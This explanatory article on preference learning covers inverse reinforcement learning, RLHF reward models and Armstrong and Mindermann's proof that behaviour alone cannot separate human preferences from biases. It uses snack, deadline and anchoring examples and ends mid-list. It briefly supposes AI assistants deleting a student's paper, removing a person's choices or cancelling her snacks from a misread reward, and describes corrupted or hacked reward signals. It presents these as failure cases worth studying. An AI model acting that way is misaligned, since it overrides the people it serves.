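# Learning human preferences: optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about human error

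## Why does it matter how people err when an AI learns what they want?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. People make mistakes, so a system that learns only from their choices needs some assumption about how those choices go wrong. Depending on that assumption, the same behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about what a person wants.

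*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Suppose an AI assistant has watched this happen and has to help with the next paper. If it attributes the missed deadline to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, it concludes that the student wanted to submit on time and would benefit from a more realistic schedule. If it attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, giving too much weight to rewards that come soon, it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that the assistant could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing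 it again.

The assistant might instead attribute the missed deadline to chance. Then it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the student also misses the next four deadlines, chance becomes a poor explanation, and the assistant will start to conclude that the student doesn't care much about deadlines.

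The planning fallacy probably does explain why real students finish late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they would submit. The average forecast was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they forecast, and only about half finished by the date they gave when assuming that everything went as badly as possible. Students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but the forecasts were too early on average, and collecting more of them would not remove that bias. An AI that attributed the students' lateness to preference would therefore become more confident in this wrong conclusion as it observed more students.

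### Preferences, planners and policies

Formal models represent a person's preferences as a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number, higher for better. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect the two with a planner p, a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that happens between wanting and doing, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy are called a decomposition of it.

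A person makes an error when they choose something other than what would best serve their preferences. A bias is a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction each time.

The student's behaviour can be decomposed in at least two ways. In one, R places a high value on submitting in time, but p greatly underestimates how long the work will take. In the other, R places a high value on working late at the keyboard, and p plans perfectly for it. Both pairs produce the same policy π, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which decomposition is true.

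The literature treats beliefs in two ways. In the planner notation, the belief that a paper takes two weeks is part of p. Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* (2020), which introduced the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, represents beliefs separately. In its diagram, beliefs and preferences feed an "action selector", and bias is the way this selector differs from an ideally rational maximiser of the person's preferences. The student's two-week forecast is then a false belief, although a bias may well have produced it. The difference is mostly in how beliefs are classified, but it has some practical importance, because an assistant can often correct a false belief by supplying a fact, but telling someone about a temptation rarely removes it.

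### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

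The other main method, which developers of language models rely on, uses comparisons. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A network called a reward model then learns to score answers so that a wider gap between two scores means people more reliably prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* presents it as one stage in training current models, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

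Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL, although learning a reward function from behaviour, as IRL does, is closely related to training a reward model. Both face the same difficulty with human error. The usual scoring rule in RLHF assumes that raters who pick the worse answer do so by random mistake, and that these mistakes are more likely when the answers are close in quality. If raters instead favour longer answers regardless of quality, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

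### Copying a person and doing better

A machine that only has to copy someone doesn't need a theory of error. Imitation learning learns from examples to predict what a person will do in a given situation, and as Rawat and Rust note, it doesn't have to assume that the person's action was a good one. A perfect copy of the graduate student would also start a month early and miss the deadline.

To do better than the student, a machine has to keep some of the student's behaviour (the early start) and discard some of it (the two-week estimate). It can't tell which is which from the behaviour alone, so it needs a model of how the student errs.

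Knowing people's preferences also helps predict their behaviour in conditions that nobody has yet experienced. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and they have varied too little to show directly what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and used them to forecast the effects of a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol. The forecast depends on the assumption that the buyers were choosing rationally.

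Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He was responding to a natural plan for safe AI, in which the system observes the user, infers the user's preferences, and improves the world by that standard. Christiano thought the plan was promising but relied on an optimistic assumption, that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that agent is imperfectly pursuing. To isolate this assumption, he made everything else easy. The learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered the general problem wide open even with these advantages, and even though the learner only has to produce "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the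 person wants.

In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but here the learner is already perfectly accurate, and that only lets it mimic people. To go beyond mimicry, the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes, which tells it what to do differently. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Yet the error models in use were very simple, mostly random noise, and he doubted that writing down a realistic one would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training could not find one either, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which part of a decision was good.

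Christiano thought cognitive science might fill the gap, but that it was much more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined." The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody is asking an AI to maximise.

This shows that more data alone won't solve the problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem has no solution.

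Learning from comparisons loosens the limit somewhat. A supervisor can often recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it, so a system trained on her judgements can outperform her. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says the reason to collect preference data at all is that judging is far easier than generating. The system is still limited, but by what people can judge rather than by what they can do. For example, the graduate student might well prefer a two-week schedule to a five-week schedule for the same paper.

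### What a learner can assume about error

The simplest assumption is that people make no errors. Early inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beat the alternatives. Taken strictly, the no-error assumption fits real data badly, because a perfect maximiser in the same situation would nearly always make the same choice, while real people vary. Economists can reconcile the assumption with this variation by supposing that the person sees something relevant that the observer cannot, so an optimal choice only looks random to the observer.

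Most current methods assume that people err at random. The standard version, Boltzmann rationality, assumes people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip. These slips are useful to a learner because people pick a nearly-as-good option more often than a terrible one, which reveals how they rank the options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that what a learner can recover depends heavily on this assumption. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero with practice, it can in general recover the person's preferred action in each situation but nothing else about their preferences. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, there are guarantees on how closely it can recover the whole reward function, depending on how often the person visited each situation.

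A learner can also assume that people err systematically, in known ways. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into their model of the person and inferred them together with the preferences. In one of their examples, someone eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that doesn't allow for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model slightly favors the opposite conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Their example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit is clearer, because a model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

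The approach works only for biases that somebody has already described. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) applies it to people who give rare dangers, such as a robot colliding with someone, more or less weight than their probability warrants. A learner that ignores this can mistake an attitude to risk for a difference in how much people care about the outcomes. Modelling this weighting let the learner infer the rewards of risk-sensitive choosers more accurately, but the method has not yet been tested on human subjects.

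If nobody knows the bias in advance, the learner might be able to learn it from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that a method must either assume the behaviour model or learn it from data, since no method can infer both the reward function and the behaviour model from behaviour alone. Learning the behaviour model still requires extra information or assumptions. Shah and colleagues tried two approaches, one using tasks where the learner already knows what the person wants and the other assuming that the person is close to optimal.

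The most pessimistic assumption is that error and preference cannot be separated, because nothing in the person's psychology distinguishes them. Armstrong's two scenarios address whether this is true. In the optimistic scenario, a learner can separate preferences, beliefs and biases roughly as people do, given a few normative assumptions (assumptions about someone's preferences, beliefs or biases that cannot be established by observing behaviour alone). In the pessimistic scenario, the three are so entangled that even many labelled examples do not separate them.

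### All of a person's values, or enough for a task

How people err matters more for some uses of AI than for others. Rohin Shah, the first author of the missed-deadline paper, distinguished between these uses in two essays. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes trying to learn a utility function that captures human values well enough that an AI maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Christiano's puzzle is about doing this with unlimited data and computing power.

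One reader of the essay suggested avoiding the problem by first asking people how they want their lives to go. The AI would then work out which future lives fit the answer and learn the full utility function only from those lives. Shah replied that this proposal also contains a model of error, in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most but could still be wrong. For instance, people might say that they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI argue with them about their values.

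*What is narrow value learning?* (2019) sets a smaller goal: producing the behaviour people want within a limited domain, with no promise about novel circumstances. Domains range from narrow ones, such as learning which foods someone likes, to broad ones, such as working out their life goals and helping to achieve them. Christiano conceded that inference already works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. The Google Maps result supports this. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

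The graduate student's assistant could fall anywhere along this range, depending on its task. To block out time in a calendar, it needs to know little more than that the student wants the paper in on time and that papers take longer than people expect. To advise the student on whether to stay in research, it would need to know why the student keeps missing deadlines. The planning fallacy might be the cause, or the missed deadlines might be the best available evidence that the student would rather be doing something else.

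## Can enough data about behaviour reveal what a person wants?

No amount of behavioural data is enough on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, gave their learner the person's whole policy, so more observation would teach it nothing. The only task left is to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a person's reward function, even if the person chooses perfectly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best course of action nor the ranking of outcomes, so a learner doesn't need to tell the two versions apart. Other ambiguity arises because the person has only acted in certain circumstances. If the person chooses perfectly, a learner can resolve it by watching them in enough different environments. If the person may be making mistakes, there is a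 further, more serious ambiguity that observing them in new environments may not resolve.

### Five explanations of two snacks

Suppose a woman's office provides an afternoon snack. On some days she chooses it in the morning from an order form, and she always picks fruit. On other days she chooses it in the afternoon from a trolley, and she always picks cake. If she faces no other situations, her whole policy π is "fruit in the morning, cake in the afternoon".

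Most people would say she wants fruit but gives in to temptation when cake is in front of her. To write this as a decomposition, let the reward function give fruit 1 and cake 0 at any time of day. In the morning, her planner picks the option with the higher reward. When the trolley is there, the planner adds 2 to the cake's score before comparing, so cake beats fruit by 2 to 1.

In an early post, *Humans have no values*, Armstrong listed four other kinds of pair that fit a person's behaviour exactly as well as a plausible pair like this one. The table applies them to the snacks. The greedy planner in the second row takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function paired with it gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

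| Reading | Morning reward (fruit, cake) | Afternoon reward (fruit, cake) | How the planner chooses | What a helpful AI would provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Fruit in the morning and cake in the afternoon, whatever the rewards | Anything or nothing |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Fruit in the morning, cake in the afternoon |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Cake in the morning, fruit in the afternoon |
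| Temptation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward, after adding 2 to cake if the trolley is there | Fruit both times |
| Negated temptation | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward, after subtracting 2 from cake if the trolley is there | Cake both times |

All five rows give fruit in the morning and cake in the afternoon. The last row is the least obvious. She prefers cake (0) to fruit (−1), but her planner picks the option that looks worst, so she orders fruit in the morning. In the afternoon, the trolley lowers the cake's score to −2, so it looks worse than fruit and she gets the cake she prefers by accident.

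An AI trying to help her would act differently under each reading. On the indifferent reading, nothing matters to her, so the AI could cancel the snacks without making her worse off. On the greedy reading, she already gets what she wants, so the AI should change nothing. On the anti-greedy reading, she chooses wrongly every time, so the AI should reverse each choice. If she wants fruit but gives in to temptation, the AI could have her order in the morning or send the trolley past someone else's desk. If the negated version is right, it should write "cake" on her order form and keep the trolley coming. Between them, the four readings with non-zero rewards recommend every possible combination of snacks.

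Even on the sensible reading, if she reliably chooses badly in the afternoon, an AI that maximises her reward function does best by taking that choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann point this out in an appendix and acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination.

### Any reward function will fit

The five readings are only some of those possible. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with her loving fruit, loving cake or hating both.

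Observation restricts the planner only slightly more, ruling out only planners that cannot produce π from any reward function. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described inferring rationality and preferences together from behaviour as "mathematically completely impossible". A learner has to assume something about a person's rationality to infer their preferences, or the reverse.

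Probability theory doesn't remove the need for an assumption. To work out how likely her behaviour would be if she wanted fruit, a learner has to add up the possible planners, giving each a weight:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

The weights P(p) are the learner's assumptions, set before it sees any data, about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

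A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well an AI can avoid doing much harm by acting cautiously when it doesn't know a person's reward function. The paper studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly faulty signal, a corrupted version of what a perfect planner would do.

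The theorem concerns regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Write σ for the AI's own policy, to keep it apart from the woman's. If V(σ, R) is the total reward that σ can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could expect, then

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

and for every policy σ,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function that it cannot rule out is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

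Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the AI acts for t steps. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirrored one, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different fault in the signal makes the observations come out the same. The AI can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns G in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirrored one. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy could earn in the original world. The AI's regret there is M − G. In the mirrored world the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger one must be at least half of that. Everitt and colleagues choose the world in which M − m is greatest, which gives the bound.

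The snack example shows how weak this guarantee is. If the reward for each snack on a single afternoon is between −1 and 1, an AI that always serves fruit risks a regret of 2, because fruit could be worth −1 and cake 1. An AI that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0 in that case, so its regret is 1. The theorem implies that no policy can have a worst-case regret below 1. Without an assumption about how she errs, an AI that has watched her for a lifetime still can't guarantee a better result than the coin toss.

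This result bounds the worst case but doesn't show that the worst case is likely. Everitt and colleagues didn't find it surprising, because if every kind of fault is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. Their robot could distrust the reward it observes in the shower and bake cakes instead, but then it has to consider that the reward for cakes may be the false one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

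Results like these, which learning theorists call no-free-lunch theorems, are often harmless in practice. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue in infinitely many ways, but a learner that prefers simple rules will guess 10 and usually be right. The paper's main contribution, however, is to show why a preference for simple explanations won't reliably lead a learner to the temptation reading.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain them. For a decomposition, the program has to output both the planner and the reward function.

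Running p on R gives π, so any such program contains enough to generate the policy, and no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for π needs only a short addition to become a program for any one of the first three pairs in the table. For the indifferent pair, the addition sets all rewards to zero and makes the planner return π whatever the reward. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to any action that matches π and 0 to the rest, and makes the planner pick the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy addition is the greedy one with two more minus signs. These additions stay the same length however complex the person is.

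It follows that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are all among the simplest decompositions of any policy, with complexity within a constant c of the minimum (Proposition 7). Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, and none of them explains anything about the person.

Proposition 8 concerns the pair of planner and reward function that people would endorse. Negating both leaves the behaviour the same and changes the program's length by at most c, so "She wants fruit but gives in to temptation" and its negated version are about equally simple. A learner might still slightly favour one, since a few extra symbols make a program a little less probable on a simplicity measure. But the size of that advantage depends on the programming language, and observing her cannot change it.

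Opposite preferences can also explain the same act in ordinary life, without assuming that someone's planner systematically picks the worst option. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is stronger. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

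### How much of this is proved

Both propositions depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the temptation reading, which would make that reading the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one that can carry out the steps above (running a planner on a reward function, wrapping a policy in a new pair, adding minus signs) with no more than c of added complexity. They leave how small c must be to intuition, and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Given such a language, they prove both propositions.

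They also conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the decomposition people would endorse is not close to the minimum complexity, so a simplicity rule would favour the degenerate ones over it. They argue for this but don't prove it. A proof would be difficult because it would need a formal definition of the endorsed decomposition, and producing one would come close to solving the original problem.

Their case starts from how much detail the endorsed decomposition must contain. In the snack example, a single number, 2, stood for the whole strength of temptation. For a real person, we would need to know whether the pull is stronger when she is tired, whether it extends to biscuits and how quickly it fades once the trolley has gone. Psychologists know that irrelevant numbers can anchor people's judgements of price, but knowing that a bias exists doesn't supply these details. The degenerate pairs need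 none of them, because she never loses anything by her choices on the greedy and indifferent readings, and she loses the same amount every time on the anti-greedy reading.

That detail might already be present in her policy, in which case including it would require nothing extra. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this because people disagree when they judge the same behaviour. They cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same acts in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would then contain information about the person judging the behaviour as well as the person being judged. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found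 one.

These arguments make it plausible that the endorsed decomposition is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, which is already enormous for a human being. That program might be modular, with parts that correspond to wants and temptations, in which case the endorsed decomposition would add little complexity. The disagreement between judges is the most relevant evidence, because it suggests that some choices are missing from the policy, though it doesn't show how many.

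The main argument doesn't depend much on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, the degenerate readings are simpler than the endorsed one. If it is false, the endorsed reading is about as simple as the degenerate readings and its own negation. It might be a few symbols shorter than they are in one language and a few symbols longer in another, and such a small difference is a poor basis for deciding what to do to someone.

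Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs seems to count against the greedy pair, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner can avoid this extra computation by recognising that kind of reward function and running the policy directly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as a woman who is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon.

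### Why this is worse than rival theories in physics

Scientists also face theories that no evidence can distinguish between, and this rarely troubles them. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probability. The angel theory is needlessly complicated and probably false, but an engineer who believed it would launch satellites into the same orbits.

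The five readings of the snacks are just as interchangeable for anyone who only needs predictions, such as a caterer deciding how much fruit to buy. They aren't interchangeable for an AI that acts on her preferences, because it would be maximising the part that differs between them. A commenter on the post pointed out a similar exception in physics, where someone who cared about angels might act differently if they believed the angel theory.

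A policy π already includes what a person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. A learner that knows π can therefore answer every "what if" question about her behaviour and still not know which snack to give her. Physics is different because its data leave "what if" questions open. A physicist could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that happens next. That law fits all the data but can't be used to predict what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists want to know that, and a preference for simplicity appears to help them find better laws. Its success there doesn't show that it would also reveal what a person wants.

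### Objections from reviewers

Armstrong and Mindermann presented the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2018. Its three published reviews differ considerably. One reviewer praised the paper's quality and the generality of its setup. Another complained that it made strong claims with few facts behind them, since it included no experiment with people. That reviewer also observed that existing methods don't guarantee finding the true reward function either, yet still perform nearly as well as the expert they learn from.

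An experiment would not have affected the theorems, which already assume perfect data. The point about performance is fair if a machine only has to match an expert, since even the greedy pair reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but not if the machine is supposed to do better than the expert.

The remaining reviewer, whose objections were the most specific, said the no-free-lunch result was not new because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, with the corrupted signal in the role of the planner. The reviewer considered it new that simplicity doesn't help, but objected that the draft's supporting theorem assumed, without enough justification, that human bias is complex even given the policy. The reviewer also wanted an upper limit on the constant c, because being "among the simplest" means little if c is large. The authors' reply on complexity persuaded the reviewer to raise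 the score, but the reviewer still did not consider the no-free-lunch result new. The published paper credits the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues, presents the complexity claim as a conjecture, and still gives no number for c.

### People seem to manage it

Almost everyone would call the afternoon cake a lapse, and the woman herself might agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about her must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching her. The ease with which people read each other's preferences therefore doesn't show that behaviour alone reveals them.

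In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong gives the example of a company that wants to train a neural network to remove clickbait, which he roughly defines as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers pick the first examples, label doubtful cases, audit the results and fix what look like bugs. At each step they rely on their own sense of what readers really want. Armstrong thinks this could work, because people make very similar assumptions about one another. He expects problems when the filter is applied to unfamiliar material, or when the users' assumptions differ from the programmers'.

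In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that the assumptions are so hard to notice because people predict others with the same "empathy machinery" that they use to understand themselves. Working out what the woman wants therefore does help a human observer predict what she will do. An AI that predicts her by other means has no such reason to arrive at human preferences. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong."

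A commenter on that post, Veedrac, objected that preferences are real, whatever numbers a model assigns to them. Veedrac compared them to temperature, which can be represented on a scale that runs upwards or downwards, though some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, a life of agony is worse for someone than a happy one, and an observer who understood minds well enough would know it. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any particular set of preferences in people, but said that preferences in a subjective sense were enough for his purposes. Veedrac may be right about the nature of preferences, but that would not affect the theorem. Even if agony is objectively bad, an AI could not learn this just from seeing people avoid it, because people who sought agony and always failed to find it would behave the same way.

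Asking the woman doesn't avoid the problem either, at least in principle. Her answers are part of her behaviour, so π already includes them. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is good evidence if she knows what she wants and is telling the truth. Both are reasonable assumptions, but they are still assumptions about her. The same words also fit the anti-greedy reading, in which she says the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

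### What remains possible

Preferences may still be knowable. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* responds to readers who doubted Armstrong's "radical skepticism". Armstrong agrees that most sceptical arguments, such as Descartes's demon, do not matter in practice. He thinks this one does, because an AI has to get preferences right and simplicity does not solve the problem, but he also says there are ways around it. In their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair". They hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function will let a learner infer the rest from enough data. They describe an early attempt, which assumed that people are close to rational, as a promising first try.

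In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong concluded that a machine learning system can never learn preferences from unlabelled behaviour alone, so people have to provide some supervision. A learner may also not need to find the true reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* suggests looking for "robust" reward functions, which would still lead to the desired behaviour if a machine optimised them in a different environment, though someone would have to say which behaviour is desired.

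The supervision has to distinguish between plausible readings as well as exclude absurd ones. *Humans have no values* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, and then presses another. Armstrong notes that the intervention could be like coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what gives the agent pleasure. The cake trolley can be interpreted in the same ways. It might override the woman's real wish for fruit or free her from ordering fruit to impress her colleagues, or she might like different things at different times of day.

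Two assumptions would be enough to choose between these. If she makes no mistakes when she orders in the morning, and wants the same thing in the afternoon, then she wants fruit. Someone who thinks that people show their real tastes only when the food is in front of them would rely on her afternoon choice instead, and conclude that she wants cake.

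## What do the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios claim?

Both scenarios accept that a learner needs normative assumptions, but they differ over how much it can learn with a few of them. Armstrong described the scenarios in August 2020 because he kept meeting readers who thought the impossibility result was either irrelevant or a claim that nobody can really know anything.

Armstrong starts with what a learner might find if it searched behaviour for patterns. Statisticians often summarise data with a few underlying quantities. Principal component analysis, for example, looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Applied to the graduate student's policy π, it might return a number that goes up whenever the student works late. Armstrong expects such a number to reflect a mixture of enjoyment of the work, a wrong forecast and impatience. Simple methods can't regularly return quantities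 that reflect preferences alone, because they would then separate preferences from everything else, which the impossibility result rules out.

This argument overlooks a possibility. A quantity in the learner's model could follow the student's preferences exactly, even if nothing in the behaviour marked it as a preference. The learner would then have correctly separated the preferences from the other causes of the behaviour, and would only need to be told which was which. A handful of labels can do that, but they can't easily teach the learner the separation itself, so much of the disagreement between the scenarios is about whether such quantities exist.

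### How a few labels might be enough

In the optimistic scenario, people give the learner a small set D of labelled examples. Armstrong's samples include the statements that anchoring in a described situation is a bias and that people are "at least weakly rational". Programmers may also add to D unintentionally, as when the developers of the clickbait filter fix apparent bugs. The learner uses these examples to form its own three categories, which Armstrong writes as preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. The asterisks mark them as the learner's generalisations, which may not match what people mean by the words, though in this scenario they match closely.

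A short list of examples, D, may contain far less information than a full account of someone's preferences and biases. Armstrong answers that people have already written down much of the rest in psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. He calls this wider record D′ and compares D to a key that unlocks it. Once D has given the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, the learner can read a paper on anchoring as a description of a flaw in human judgement, and can start to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

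D′ is not enough without D, because writing is behaviour too, like the woman's answers about her snacks. Armstrong compares such writing to a dishonest politician's speech. If a politician tells every town that it is the finest in the country, a sensible listener learns about the politician but not about the towns. A learner could treat all of psychology this way, predicting which papers psychologists will write, and in what words, without taking any of them as true. Even if the learner had the policies of every human being, full rationality would still be one of the simplest explanations, with D′ treated as things that people say for their own purposes.

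In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggested that D might be as small as one instruction if the AI already understood human concepts. The instruction would tell the AI to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. A commenter asked whether he, as someone who understands human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions that way. Armstrong said no, but he expected the result to be much closer than other approaches would get, and thought that it might be possible to refine it. An AI following this instruction would also have to work out which parts of the research are only roughly true, and the research on anchoring shows that this can be hard.

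### A bias that looks like a taste

Armstrong takes the pessimistic scenario seriously mainly because he thinks some biases are more like preferences than like other biases. His example is anchoring, in which hearing a number tends to pull the next number a person names towards it.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known demonstration with prices. In the experiment, 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest.

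Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers point out that the digits are assigned at random, so the groups should have had the same tastes and the same knowledge of wine. Yet their average offers for one bottle of Côtes du Rhône were $27.91 and $8.64.

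The effect also appears when people know what they are pricing, so ignorance about the products doesn't fully explain it. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT, then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

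Later research casts doubt on the size of these effects. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and report that later results were weaker and less consistent than the strong early ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from across the social sciences, found a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive. The keyboard experiment had both features. Armstrong's argument requires only some effect, however small, but a learner that treated the 2003 figures as accurate would correct people's prices by far too much.

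In *Anchoring vs taste* (2019), Armstrong imagines a shopper who watches a film scene and then says what a bar of chocolate is worth. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In another, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The shopper offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts. Most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste. But the record of the shopper's behaviour shows only that, in both cases, a detail in the film changed the offer by £2.

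Armstrong distinguishes the anchoring bias from the preference for nuts by looking at how the shopper's mind sets a price. One part of the mind lists the features that seem relevant and gets a price from another part. The list includes the nuts but not the wheel, which affects the price anyway. Even knowing this mechanism, he has to add the normative assumption that features missing from the list don't matter to the shopper. He then describes a non-human agent that behaves identically but lists the wheel and omits the nuts. For that agent, he accepts that anchoring is a preference and paying more for nuts is a bias.

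Such readings multiply quickly. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong describes a bidder at an auction who offers €40 for milk chocolate, described as "sweet", and €30 for dark, described as "sour". She adds €10 to either bid if the announcer has just mentioned the number 60, and subtracts €10 if the number was 0. The number may be biasing her, or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has heard. As for the chocolate, there are three possibilities:

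- She prefers milk.
- She prefers dark, but the pleasant associations of the word "sweet" distort her bids.
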